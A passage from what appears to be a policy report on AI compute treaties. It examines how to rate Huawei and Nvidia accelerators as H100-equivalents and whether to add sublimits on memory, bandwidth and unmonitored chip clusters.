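DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, which takes about 74 billion operations. On that basis, the 910C reached roughly 28 percent of its 8-bit peak in prefill and 10 percent in decode, compared with 24 and 8 percent for the H100. These numbers suggest that the 910C should count for nearly a fifth more than the H100 per unit of peak performance, rather than less.

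There are good reasons to be cautious about these figures. Huawei and its partner SiliconFlow produced the Ascend results themselves and took the Nvidia results from other people's reports, so nobody ran the systems side by side. In decode, the 910Cs served 96 requests at once per chip, while the H100s and the test-profile H800s served 128. The decode figures for both the 910C and the H100 also assume that a technique for guessing the next token in advance succeeds 70 percent of the time.

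The 910C's 17 percent lead in decode per unit of compute may also come entirely from its memory bandwidth rather than from better software. Bandwidth usually limits decode, and the 910C has more of it for each operation it can perform. When the same results are measured against bandwidth instead, the 910C is 6 percent worse, producing about 607 tokens a second for every terabyte a second, compared with about 648 for the H100.

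The results also depended heavily on the test conditions. Zuo and colleagues got 2,733 tokens a second from each 910C when prompts were short and each token could take up to 50 milliseconds, but only 538 when prompts were longer and each token had to arrive within 15 milliseconds. A negotiator who could choose the test could therefore change the chip's apparent value by a factor of five.

Training results are just as hard to turn into an exchange rate. Huawei reported utilisation of about 30 percent when it trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters, on some 6,000 Ascend chips. For Llama 3, Meta reported 38 to 43 percent on up to 16,000 H100s. This gap doesn't by itself justify discounting Ascend chips by about a quarter, because the models differ. Pangu Ultra MoE sends each token to a few of its 256 specialised parts, which means much more traffic between chips, while Llama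 3 uses all its parameters for every token. Huawei reported more than 50 percent when it trained an earlier Pangu model that works like Llama 3 in this respect. All three figures come from the companies that did the training.

The best evidence for a discount is Epoch AI's account of DeepSeek's attempt to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek reportedly couldn't complete a run even after Huawei sent engineers to help, so it went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI concludes that Huawei's chips probably deliver less than their H100-equivalents suggest. That may well be right for training, but the failed run doesn't show what percentage discount a treaty should use.

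Suppose the parties agreed anyway to count each 910C at a quarter less, as 0.59 H100s instead of 0.79. China could then own 1,688,000 of them instead of 1,266,000. If Huawei's software later caught up with Nvidia's, the fleet would do the work of 1.33 million H100s while still counting as one million, without China breaking any rule or buying another chip.

Better software can raise utilisation quickly. Huawei reworked its training system for Pangu Ultra MoE and raised each chip's output by more than half, from a starting utilisation that it put at about 19 percent. The output of Nvidia's systems also depends on software. Epoch AI cites tests in which one rack of B300-class chips produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one serving program and 9,228 with another. A state that expected a discount would also have a reason to submit poor results before signing and save its better software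 for later.

US export controls provide a precedent for building achieved performance into a formula. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) changed how the United States measured supercomputers, following an agreement among 40 states. The new formula multiplied a machine's peak speed by 0.9 if it used vector processors, which work on long rows of numbers at once, and by 0.3 if it didn't. Officials based the weights on tests and called the lower one a rough approximation. Under the formula, a vector machine needed an export licence if its peak speed exceeded 0.83 trillion operations a second, while other machines needed one only above 2.5 trillion.

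Those weights depended on the processor's design, which the owner couldn't change with a software update. They also determined which machines needed a licence, so an error meant officials reviewed too many or too few exports. An error in a treaty's exchange rate would affect a rival's whole fleet.

### A discount for slow memory

The plain rate counts the Ascend 950PR and the 950DT at 0.51 each, though the 950DT reads its memory two and a half times as fast. China could reasonably ask for a lower rate for the 950PR. Unlike utilisation, memory bandwidth is a property of the hardware, and inspectors could test it.

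The choice of exchange rate would matter a good deal. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, worth 880,000 H100-equivalents, and that half of the chips will be 950PRs. At the plain rate, those 750,000 chips would count as about 380,000 H100-equivalents. If the parties halved the rate for 950PRs, the same chips would count as about 190,000.

The discount would be fair for a 950PR that had to do every job alone, but Huawei designed the chip to share the work. Xu presented the 950PR as a chip for prefill, which needs a lot of arithmetic and less bandwidth, and the 950DT as a chip for decode and training. The CloudMatrix test also separated prefill from decode, but used one type of chip for both. A 950PR that only processes prompts loses little from its slow memory, so its owner would get the discount with little of the disadvantage it is meant to offset.

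For example, China could fill half of the example ceiling with 950PRs counted at half weight and the other half with 950DTs. It would then have 1,975,000 of the 950PRs and 987,500 of the 950DTs. Their combined arithmetic speed would equal that of 1.5 million H100s, 50% more than the ceiling allows. China could also start with a fleet of 950PRs that was at a real disadvantage and add the 950DTs years later, when its factories could make enough HBM.

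Giving the discount only to chips working alone would close the gap, but inspectors would have to know what each chip was doing, and an owner can change that in minutes. The discount also wouldn't be a reliable concession to China, because American AI companies could claim it too. Epoch AI points out that Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 has the same 4-bit speed and memory bandwidth as the 950PR, and suspects that American companies may already use it for prefill.

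### A weight for memory bandwidth

Negotiators could instead charge for bandwidth directly. If $w$ is the weight they give it, a chip's price would be

$$P = (1-w)\,\frac{\text{TPP}}{15{,}800} + w\,\frac{B}{3.35}$$

where $B$ is the chip's memory bandwidth in terabytes a second and 3.35 is the H100's. With $w = 0$ this is the plain rate, and with $w = 1$ only bandwidth counts. The middle column below uses a weight of a quarter, purely as an illustration.

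| Accelerator | Plain price (highest TPP) | Price with a quarter weight on bandwidth | Price by bandwidth alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 1.19 |
| B300 | 3.80 | 3.45 | 2.39 |
| Rubin | 8.86 | 8.29 | 6.57 |
| Ascend 910C | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Ascend 950PR | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Ascend 950DT | 0.51 | 0.68 | 1.19 |

The weight favours the United States. The newest American chips would count for less against the ceiling and the 950DT for a third more, because Huawei's better chips have more bandwidth per operation than Nvidia's. The largest all-950DT fleet allowed would shrink from 1,975,000 chips to about 1,474,000, while the largest all-B300 fleet would grow from 263,000 to 290,000. If chips were weighted by bandwidth alone, one B300 would use as much of the ceiling as two 950DTs, compared with five if they were weighted by 16-bit performance and seven and a half under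 the highest-TPP rule.

Epoch AI's production estimates also show a smaller gap in memory bandwidth than in computing power. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made HBM, Nvidia would out-produce it in 2026 by nearly 200 to 1 in computing power but by 71 to 1 in memory bandwidth. For 2028 the estimates are about 100 to 1 and 32 to 1. The United States could cite the bandwidth figures as a sign that TPP understates what China is building, and China could answer that it would still be far behind on either measure.

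A bandwidth weight is harder to exploit than the other two corrections. Inspectors can test a chip's bandwidth, and because the weight applies to every chip all the time, an owner can't avoid it by changing what a chip is used for. But $w$ has no correct value. A low value suits prefill and most training, while a high one suits decode, and each side would argue for the mix of work that favored its chips. American officials faced a similar problem with supercomputers. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, they considered formulas that included memory or interconnect bandwidth, but decided against them because the terms were hard to define or the data belonged to the manufacturers.

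The weight wouldn't cap bandwidth either, because a state could still fill its ceiling with memory-rich chips, even though each would count for more. Scher and colleagues left memory out of their unit because they judged that it mattered less than the number of operations a second. But they added a separate memory threshold, so a cluster needs monitoring if it exceeds either 16 H100-equivalents or 1,280 GB of accelerator memory. A national ceiling could likewise leave the exchange rate unchanged and limit bandwidth separately.

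### Deciding between a plain rate and a corrected one

The argument for a corrected rate is fairness. The plain rate rates two Ascend 950 chips equally when one is plainly better, and it counts 16-bit speed against the 910C even though some developers don't need that speed. If China's engineers believed their fleet could do only three-quarters of the work of an American fleet with the same total, calling the two fleets equal wouldn't persuade them. Officials corrected a formula in 2006 because the old one overstated some machines' scientific computing power by as much as a factor of two, and an error of that size would be worth correcting here too.

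The CloudMatrix results suggest a smaller error, at least for running models. The 910C handled about 90 percent as many tokens a second as the H100 in both prefill and decode, but the plain rate counts it as 79 percent of an H100. The plain rate therefore seems to undercount the 910C by about an eighth. This estimate is too uncertain to write into a permanent formula, because it rests on results from one model, reported by the chip's maker, and the training evidence may suggest that the plain rate overcounts the 910C.

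The plain rate is also much easier to administer. It needs only one figure per chip model, which a laboratory can test on a few samples. Some companies already have to work this figure out, since the American export rules reproduced by CustomsMobile require applicants for AI chip export licences to state the total TPP of each item. Testing would still be worthwhile, because two Huawei figures for the 910C disagree. Xu's total for 384 chips implies a rate of 0.79 H100-equivalents per chip, while the 8-bit speed behind Zuo and colleagues' ratios implies 0.76. Over a million chips, the difference is about 28,000 H100-equivalents.

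On balance, the parties should start with a plain exchange rate and adjust it only for a difference that is built into the chip, can't be worked around by its owner after signature, and is larger than the disagreement between tests. Utilisation doesn't meet this standard because software changes, and the slow-memory discount doesn't because owners can pair chips. The 910C's lack of 8-bit floating point comes closest, but a special rate for one ageing chip would hardly be worth negotiating. Zuo and colleagues found that, across 16 tests, DeepSeek-R1 was about as accurate with 8-bit integers on the 910C as through DeepSeek's own service, so the handicap mainly affects training. Epoch AI also expects Huawei to use up the stockpiled foreign memory behind most of its remaining 910Cs during 2026.

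A clause on these lines might read:

> An accelerator counts as its total processing performance divided by 15,800, using the number format that gives the highest result and excluding any gain from sparsity or data compression. The Parties shall list the figure for each version of each model in an annex. No Party may reduce a figure because of software, utilisation or intended use.

If China still wanted compensation for weaker software, the parties could give it a larger total for a fixed period. A 25% discount on an all-910C fleet would give China up to 333,000 extra H100-equivalents for as long as the treaty lasted. An extra allowance of, say, 100,000 for three years would be visible to both sides and end on a set date, whether or not Huawei's software had caught up. But American negotiators might find an openly unequal ceiling harder to defend at home than a technical correction few people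 would notice, which is probably the main reason a corrected rate could return late in the talks.

The plain rate barely limits memory bandwidth. An H20 reads its memory faster than an H100 but counts as only 0.15 of one, so a state could use its whole ceiling on H20s and have nearly eight times the memory bandwidth of an H100 fleet under the same ceiling.

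## Finding where a fleet could concentrate under one ceiling

The H20 stands out because it has a lot of memory bandwidth for the share of the ceiling it uses. Negotiators can look for similar cases by dividing each chip type's amount of some property, such as memory bandwidth, by the number of H100-equivalents the chip counts as. A state that wanted as much of that property as possible would buy the type with the highest result. If this gave it far more of the property than the negotiators intended, its fleet would be concentrated.

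### The most that a ceiling allows

Suppose a fleet has $n_i$ chips of type $i$. Each one uses $f_i$ of the ceiling $F$ and has $m_i$ of the property. Let $r$ be the highest value of $m_i/f_i$ among the chips a state can get. Then $m_i$ is never more than $r f_i$, so the fleet's total is

$$\sum_i n_i m_i \;\le\; r\sum_i n_i f_i \;\le\; rF$$

The first inequality follows from the definition of $r$, and the second from the ceiling. A fleet of only the type with the highest ratio has $F/f$ chips and a total of $(F/f)\times m = rF$, which is the maximum. Swapping some of those chips for a type with a lower ratio reduces the total, because the new chips yield less per unit of the ceiling. The fleet that reaches the maximum therefore has only one type of chip, unless two types tie for the highest ratio.

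In the Northland example, the highest ratio is 2 memory modules per unit, so the ceiling allows at most 200 modules, the number in Northland's fleet of weak chips.

A compute ceiling does not limit $r$. A new chip with more memory per operation raises $r$ without any change to the treaty. Devices with plenty of memory and almost no arithmetic capacity would count so little toward the ceiling that their owner could accumulate practically unlimited memory.

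### An all-H20 fleet

The table applies the calculation to memory, using the highest-TPP rule and the example ceiling. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the specifications for the H200 and the A100, which was Nvidia's main AI chip before the H100. An exabyte is a million terabytes, and a petabyte is a thousand terabytes.

| Fleet of one type | Chips | Memory bandwidth (exabytes a second) | Compared with H100s | Memory (petabytes) |
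|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 6,670,000 | 26.7 | 8.0 | 640 |
| Ascend 950DT | 1,975,000 | 7.9 | 2.4 | 284 |
| A100 | 3,165,000 | 6.3 | 1.9 | 253 |
| H200 | 1,000,000 | 4.8 | 1.4 | 141 |
| Ascend 910C | 1,266,000 | 4.1 | 1.2 | 162 |
| H100 | 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 80 |
| Ascend 950PR | 1,975,000 | 3.2 | 0.9 | 253 |
| Rubin | 113,000 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 33 |
| B300 | 263,000 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 76 |

All nine fleets have the same rated computing power, but the H20 fleet has nearly 13 times the memory bandwidth of the B300 fleet. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after American export rules restricted chips with a high TPP. It cut the chip's arithmetic throughput by 85 percent and kept the fast memory, which is the kind of design a limit on compute alone encourages.

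The A100 fleet has nearly twice the bandwidth of the H100 fleet, although the A100 is the older chip. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. If that trend continues, a state could concentrate bandwidth by keeping old chips.

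An all-H20 fleet would be expensive. At 400 watts each, 6.67 million H20s would draw about 2.7 gigawatts, compared with 0.7 for the H100s. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) prices an H800, the export version of the H100, at 2.85 times an H20, so the H20 fleet would cost about 2.3 times as much as a million H800s. That isn't much of a deterrent if the extra bandwidth is really worth eight times as much, but its value depends on the work the fleet does.

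### Operations per byte

Dividing a chip's peak operations a second by the bytes it can read a second gives its operations per byte, which is the number of operations it can do in the time it takes to read one byte. At 16 bits:

| Chip | Trillion operations a second | Terabytes a second | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 3.35 | 295 |
| Ascend 950DT | 500 | 4.0 | 125 |
| H20 | 148 | 4.0 | 37 |

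Each task also needs a certain number of operations for every byte the chip reads. If the chip can do more than that in the time it takes to read a byte, memory bandwidth limits its speed, and otherwise its arithmetic capacity does. When a model generates text for one user, the chip reads two bytes for each 16-bit parameter and does two operations with it, a multiplication and an addition, which is one operation per byte. An H100 would then use 1/295 of its arithmetic capacity and an H20 1/37.

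Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a formula for the time a single chip takes to produce one token for each of $b$ users:

$$\text{time} = \max\left(\frac{pN}{B},\ \frac{2Nb}{C}\right)$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, $p$ the bytes per parameter, $B$ the memory bandwidth and $C$ the operations per second. The first term is the time to read the model once, and the second is the time to do the arithmetic for all $b$ users. The two are equal when $b = pC/2B$. For 16-bit parameters $p$ is 2, so they are equal at $C/B$ users, which is the chip's operations per byte. An H20 therefore reaches its full arithmetic speed with 37 users and an H100 with 295.

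Under equal compute ceilings, the H20 fleet's advantage over the H100 fleet shrinks as the number of users per chip grows. H20s would produce eight times as many tokens as H100s with 37 users on each chip, but the same number with 295 or more, because both fleets would then be limited by the same total compute.

Erdil's simple formula leaves out the running records of users' conversations, so it makes large groups of users look easier to serve than they are. *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) finds that larger groups raise the operations per byte only in a model's feed-forward layers, which handle each token separately. They don't raise it in the attention layers, which read those records. Models like DeepSeek-R1 raise the crossover further because they use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-R1 uses about an eighteenth, so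 an operator needs about 18 times as many users to get the same use out of every parameter the chip reads. Still, *SPAD* (2025) notes that large groups can make generation depend more on compute, so bandwidth isn't always the limit.

When a chip reads a prompt, it uses each parameter it fetches for many tokens at once, so it moves far fewer bytes per operation than when it generates text. *FengHuang* (2025) estimates that the difference is roughly 100-fold for Qwen3, a Chinese model. In *HBM Is Not All You Need*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured an A100 reading prompts of about 4,000 tokens and found that it left about 97 percent of its memory bandwidth idle. Training also uses each fetched parameter for many tokens, so a state that wanted to train a large model on existing text would gain little from the H20 fleet's extra bandwidth.

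### Why bandwidth also matters in training

Reinforcement learning includes both kinds of work, since the model generates attempts and then trains on them. *AReaL-Hex* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost of each stage on H20s and H800s, using maths problems and models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Dividing the paper's costs per token by its rental prices shows how fast each chip is.

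| Stage | One H20 compared with one H800 | H20s compared with H800s under the same ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Generating attempts | 0.95 | 6.3 |
| Updating the model | 0.11 | 0.75 |

An H20 generated almost as many tokens as an H800 while counting as only 0.15 of an H100-equivalent. These figures count an H800 as one H100-equivalent, as Gao and colleagues' specifications imply. Yan and colleagues list a slower H800, which changes the last column to 4.8 and 0.57. Either way, H20s would generate roughly five or six times as many tokens as H800s under the same ceiling, which is less than their eightfold advantage in bandwidth suggests. They would also update the model more slowly than their total compute implies.

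Faster generation speeds up only part of the process. Gao and colleagues timed the training of a model that learned to fix software problems by working with real programs over many turns. Generation took 54 percent of each successful step, updating the model took 23 percent, and preparing and running the programs took most of the rest. Even instantaneous generation would make those steps only about 2.2 times as fast.

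They also compared six H20s with two H800s, which cost about the same. The H20s finished a generation-heavy maths task in 49 to 79 percent of the time the H800s needed. On a many-turn game, where the model mostly reads a growing history, the H800s took as little as 53 percent of the H20s' time. But the six H20s would count as only 0.9 H100-equivalents toward the ceiling, and the two H800s would count as 2. If speed grew in proportion to the number of chips, H20s under the same ceiling would be three to four times as fast as H800s on the maths task and at least as fast on the game. The H20 is therefore a stronger choice under a compute ceiling than comparisons at equal cost suggest.

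In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) focus on large training runs but acknowledge that future agreements may need to cover inference and later stages of training. If they do, a ceiling on compute would leave out a property that matters for both.

### When two kinds of chip do better than one

The extreme-fleet calculation maximizes one property, but chat services and reinforcement learning each have two stages that need to run at matching rates. An operator can assign each stage to the chips that suit it. In theory, this shouldn't beat an all-H20 fleet under a plain compute ceiling, because any full fleet has the same total compute and H20s have the most bandwidth of the conventional chips. In practice, the H20s in Yan and colleagues' tests updated models more slowly than their price implied, so using H800s for that stage can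 work better.

A rough estimate shows the size of the gain. In their measurements, the H800s needed about 3.5 times as long to generate a token as to train on it. If one H800 trains on a token in one unit of time, a fleet needs the following amount of its ceiling to generate and train on one token per unit of time:

| Fleet | For generating | For updating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All H800 | 3.50 | 1.00 | 4.50 |
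| All H20 | 0.56 | 1.33 | 1.89 |
| H20s generate, H800s update | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.56 |

The mixed fleet would do about 2.9 times as much as H800s alone and 1.2 times as much as H20s alone, with a little over a third of the ceiling going to H20s. With the slower H800 figure, it would do about 1.4 times as much as H20s alone. These estimates leave out the time it takes to send each new version of the model from one group of chips to the other. That took 13.5 percent of training time in Yan and colleagues' mixed cluster and 1.9 percent on H800s alone, so it could cancel much of a 20 percent gain.

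Their direct test compared a mixed cluster of 24 H800s and 24 H20s with two single-type clusters, one of 32 H800s and one of 88 H20s, at about the same rental cost. The mixed cluster was 1.49 to 2.67 times as fast as the others. It would count 10 to 14 percent less against a ceiling than the 32 H800s, so it would still beat them under a treaty. But it would count around twice as much as the 88 H20s, so the test doesn't show whether a mix beats H20s alone under the same ceiling.

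Published results for chat services need the same adjustment. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), by researchers at Moonshot AI, a Chinese AI company, and Tsinghua University, used measured timings to model two clusters of 96 chips. A mix of 32 H200s for long prompts and 64 H20s for everything else handled 54 percent more requests than 96 H20s, or about 15 percent more at equal cost. But the mix would use 41.6 H100-equivalents of the ceiling, compared with 14.4 for the H20s. The all-H20 cluster would therefore handle nearly twice as many requests per unit of the ceiling.

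A mix is more attractive to a state that is short of HBM. Wei and colleagues used four Tenstorrent chips, which have cheaper and slower graphics memory, to read prompts, and one A100 to generate answers. They compared this system with two A100s that divided the same work. Within set time limits, the mixed system answered 1.85 to 3.2 times as many requests with the three larger models, but only about half as many with the smallest.

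The mixed system would use about 2.6 times as much of a compute ceiling as the two A100s, so only its best result would be a gain under a treaty, and that gain would be about a fifth. But it had one chip with HBM instead of two, and per HBM chip it handled from about the same number of requests to more than six times as many. If a state ran out of HBM before it reached the ceiling, it would have good reason to build this kind of fleet, and a calculation based only on compute would not show this advantage.

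Splitting the stages of the work doesn't always help. *When Does Disaggregation Pay?* (2026) simulates eight models on several Nvidia chips at a fixed hourly cost. Splitting improved all eight when answers were 100 times as long as prompts, but only four when the two were equally long. In the equal-length case, split systems ran at 0.01 to 2.64 times the speed of an unsplit one.

The two kinds of chip don't have to be in the same building. In the Moonshot study, the prompt-reading cluster sent about 13 gigabits a second to the other cluster over an ordinary 100-gigabit network link. The model in that study keeps unusually small conversation records. With a more conventional model, a single eight-chip machine can produce about 60 gigabits a second. But for at least some models, negotiators can't assume that a separate data centre full of memory-rich chips is working alone.

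### High bandwidth without HBM

Some accelerators keep the model in static random-access memory (SRAM), which is small, very fast memory built into the processor. The same factory makes both, so these chips don't depend on the three big HBM suppliers.

Nvidia now sells one, the Groq 3 LPU, based on technology from the chip company Groq. Nvidia says it has 500 megabytes of SRAM and 150 terabytes a second of bandwidth. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Unveils Vera Rubin With Groq’s LPX to Break Into Inference* reports that it performs 1,200 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which makes it 0.61 of an H100-equivalent. The example ceiling would allow about 1,646,000 of them, with a combined bandwidth of 247 exabytes a second. That is 74 times the bandwidth of an all-H100 fleet and nine times that of an all-H20 fleet.

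The drawback is low memory capacity. All those LPUs together would hold about 0.8 petabytes, roughly 1 percent as much as the H100s. A model with 70 billion one-byte parameters would need 140 LPUs for its parameters alone. Ma and Patterson call SRAM-only designs insufficient for this reason, and note that both Groq and Cerebras, another maker of such chips, later had to add external memory.

Independent measurements suggest that so much bandwidth speeds up inference far less than its size implies. In *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators*, Usami, Vishwanath and Bethel (2026) ran a model with 7 billion parameters on 72 older Groq cards and on one A100. Together, the Groq cards had 3,600 times the A100's memory bandwidth and 43 times its 16-bit speed. For a single user, they took about 3 milliseconds per token, compared with 12 to 14 for the A100. But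 the A100 read prompts about 40 times as fast, and it produced more tokens in total once it served more than four users at a time. Groq's software could handle only one user and one token at a time, so newer systems may do much better. The test is still a strong reason not to treat SRAM bandwidth and HBM bandwidth as interchangeable.

Nvidia sells the LPU for use alongside its Rubin chips, and this pairing makes the LPU much more useful. A rack of 72 Rubins uses about 638 H100-equivalents of the ceiling and has 1.6 petabytes a second of memory bandwidth. Adding a rack of 256 LPUs increases that use by 24 percent and raises the total bandwidth to about 40 petabytes a second. Under the example ceiling, an American fleet of these pairs would have around 50 exabytes a second, compared with 2.5 for Rubins alone. Nvidia says the LPU racks are in full production and reports 3,400 tokens a second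 for one model with long prompts, four times as fast as the nearest rival. This is Nvidia's own account of an outside benchmark, but it gives American companies a plausible reason to buy LPUs with or without a treaty.

These chips also make memory bandwidth harder to define. An H100 has some SRAM for temporary copies of data, which its makers don't include in the 3.35 terabytes a second. A treaty that counted only HBM would put an LPU's figure at zero, but counting all SRAM would raise the figure for nearly every chip. A workable definition might count any memory that can hold a model's parameters while the model runs, though engineers could argue about borderline cases. Ma and Patterson also describe stacks of flash memory that would read as fast as HBM, and memory stacked directly on processors, so an HBM-based definition could soon be out of date.

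### Properties to test

Before agreeing on a ceiling, each side should run the calculation for every property below, covering the chips the other side owns and those its makers have announced. The last column gives the highest total found here, relative to an all-H100 fleet under the same ceiling. The memory capacity figures include the SN40L, a chip from the American company SambaNova, which *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) lists with 1.5 terabytes of ordinary memory attached.

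| Property | What to include | Highest total compared with H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | Any memory that holds the model, whatever its type | 8 times with H20s, 74 times with LPUs |
| Memory capacity | Fast memory, then all attached memory | 8 times with H20s, about 30 times with SN40Ls |
| Bandwidth between chips | Direct links within a group of chips | 6.7 times with H20s |
| Speed in each number format | 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit | 2 times, for 4-bit work on chips that support it |
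| Measured generation speed | Few and many users, short and long conversations | About 5 to 6 times with H20s, in reinforcement learning |
| Measured prompt-reading and training speed | Short and long prompts, small and large clusters | No clear gain found |
| Work that needs two stages | Every pair of chip types, including pairs in separate buildings | About 3 times, estimated for H20s with H800s |
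| Devices outside the definition of an accelerator | Memory devices with little or no arithmetic | No upper limit |

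## Choosing the sublimits

A ceiling on compute alone would let one side build a fleet of H20s with eight times the memory bandwidth of an H100 fleet with the same total compute. Negotiators could add sublimits on memory, on unmonitored clusters, on the strongest chips, or on stocks of chips and parts. For each sublimit, they would need to know which extreme fleet it rules out, which ordinary fleet it also forbids, and whether the other side could check compliance.

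### Memory

If the parties added a sublimit of 150 petabytes of memory to the example ceiling, a state could own at most 1,562,500 H20s, at 96 gigabytes each, instead of 6.67 million. The chips' combined bandwidth would be about 6 exabytes a second, down from about 27.

Those H20s would use only 23 percent of the ceiling, but the state would gain little by filling the rest. Every chip it added would bring its own memory, so the state would have to remove some H20s to stay within the memory limit. The best mix of H20s and H100s, about 833,000 H20s and 875,000 H100s, reaches both limits and still has only 6.3 exabytes a second of memory bandwidth. Rubins have faster memory, so a mix of 1.29 million H20s and 91,000 Rubins would reach 7.2 exabytes a second.

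The same sublimit also shrinks fleets that are clearly not extreme. The table compares it with a sublimit of 6 exabytes a second on bandwidth itself.

| Fleet of one type | Share of the ceiling it can use with 150 petabytes | Share with 6 exabytes a second |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 23% | 22% |
| Ascend 950DT | 53% | 76% |
| A100 | 59% | 95% |
| Ascend 950PR | 59% | 100% |
| Ascend 910C | 93% | 100% |
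| H100, H200, B300 or Rubin | 100% | 100% |

The Ascend 950PR has a lot of slow memory. A full fleet of them has less bandwidth than a fleet of H100s, yet the capacity sublimit would cut that fleet by two-fifths. The bandwidth sublimit restricts the H20 just as well without restricting the 950PR.

A capacity sublimit would also loosen as memory gets faster. The B300 and Rubin both carry 288 gigabytes, but a B300 can read through its memory 28 times a second and a Rubin 76 times. If a maker put Rubin's memory on a chip with very little arithmetic throughput, 150 petabytes of that memory would provide about 11.5 exabytes a second of bandwidth.

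Memory capacity matters in its own right because it determines how large a model a group of chips can hold and how many long conversations it can handle at once. A bandwidth sublimit would limit capacity only loosely. Under a sublimit of 6 exabytes a second and the example ceiling, a mix of 950PRs and H20s could have about 300 petabytes of memory, nearly four times as much as a fleet of H100s.

Inspectors could check either sublimit by multiplying one figure for each chip model by the number of those chips. Bandwidth is slightly easier to misstate, since a maker could use firmware to slow the memory on the chips it sells and unlock it later. The parties should therefore list the highest speed the memory is built for. The notes to a draft treaty on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* favour tracking memory, since few companies make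 HBM and a large amount of it helps to distinguish today's AI chips from others.

If the sublimit covered only HBM, accelerators with other kinds of memory would escape it. Some use graphics memory, which a broader definition could easily include. Nvidia's LPU is harder to cover, because a full fleet of LPUs has very high bandwidth but so little capacity that it would stay under a capacity sublimit even if SRAM counted.

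A bandwidth sublimit that included SRAM, by contrast, seems too strict. About 40,000 LPUs, or fewer than 160 of Nvidia's LPU racks, would use up all 6 exabytes a second, yet older Groq cards turned little of their extra bandwidth into output in independent tests. The parties could instead leave SRAM out of the bandwidth total and limit SRAM-based chips to a small share of the ceiling. A tenth would allow about 165,000 LPUs. When one LPU rack is paired with one Rubin rack, as Nvidia does, LPUs make up about a fifth of the pair's H100-equivalents, so a limit of a tenth would roughly halve the number of LPUs in a fleet of such pairs.

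### Unmonitored clusters

A cluster limit caps how many accelerators an owner may keep together without monitoring. This makes it harder to assemble a powerful system where nobody checks what the chips are doing, but it doesn't reduce what a state may own.

The most developed version comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the American non-profit that employs Scher and colleagues. Their draft agreement calls any set of AI chips that exceeds its threshold for compute (16 H100-equivalents) or memory (1,280 gigabytes) a "covered chip cluster". Chips belong to the same set if any of these is true:

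- They are in the same place.
- The links between their servers total more than 25 gigabits a second.
- Their owner has networked them to work on a task together.

The draft on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has the same three conditions but counts only compute. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains why the institute added memory. The older wording already banned using scattered chips together, but the ban was hard to enforce. An owner could spread thousands of chips over small sites and, if inspectors found one site, deny that it had anything to do with the others.

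The memory test adds more for some chips than for others. The table gives the largest group that each test would leave unmonitored, with chips rated by their highest TPP.

| Accelerator | Compute test | Memory test | Test met first as the group grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16 | 16 | Both together |
| H20 | 106 | 13 | Memory |
| Ascend 910C | 20 | 10 | Memory |
| B300 | 4 | 4 | Compute, by a small margin |
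| Rubin | 1 | 4 | Compute |
| Groq 3 LPU | 26 | 2,560 | Compute |

With a fifth B300, the group fails both tests, at 19 H100-equivalents and 1,440 gigabytes. But this result depends on the number format. If the parties rated chips by their 16-bit speed, the compute test would allow six B300s and the memory test would be stricter.

The memory test makes a large difference for the H20. A group of 106 H20s can read 424 terabytes a second, eight times as much as 16 H100s, while a group of 13 can read 52, about the same as the H100s. An owner would need about 630 sites to scatter 10,000 H100-equivalents of H20s in unmonitored groups under the website's wording, and about 5,100 under the newer wording. The LPU remains an exception because 26 of them can read 3,900 terabytes a second, but they hold only 13 gigabytes and could run only a small model.

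MIRI estimates that the memory test nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and multiplies the number of sites by five. These figures are rough because they come from a simulator that extends published experiments to sizes nobody has tried. The test should have these effects because each site usually holds a complete copy of the model when training is spread across sites. A common training method stores about 16 bytes for every parameter, so 1,280 gigabytes would fit a model of at most 80 billion parameters. An owner could get around this limit by dividing one model among several sites, but the sites would have to communicate more often.

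The limit covers some ordinary equipment. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one university building form a covered cluster, even if separate departments own them and never connect them. A single eight-chip B300 server has 2,304 gigabytes of memory, enough to require monitoring. Owners can keep their machines but must declare them and may have to move them to a monitored facility. The limit would affect few private individuals, because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

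This sublimit is the hardest to check of those considered here. According to the notes to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too, but it is unclear whether states could find sites with 1,000, and finding sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. The notes describe a possible phase-in that would start with sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and move to those above 10,000 over the next thirty, but they point out that this would give a state longer to hide its smaller sites.

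### Training across distant sites

A cluster limit is based on the assumption that small groups of chips can't do what a large one can. In conventional training, every chip shares its results with the others after each step, which would be too slow to be practical over ordinary internet connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a 671-billion-parameter model this way over a typical home connection would take about 5,000 years.

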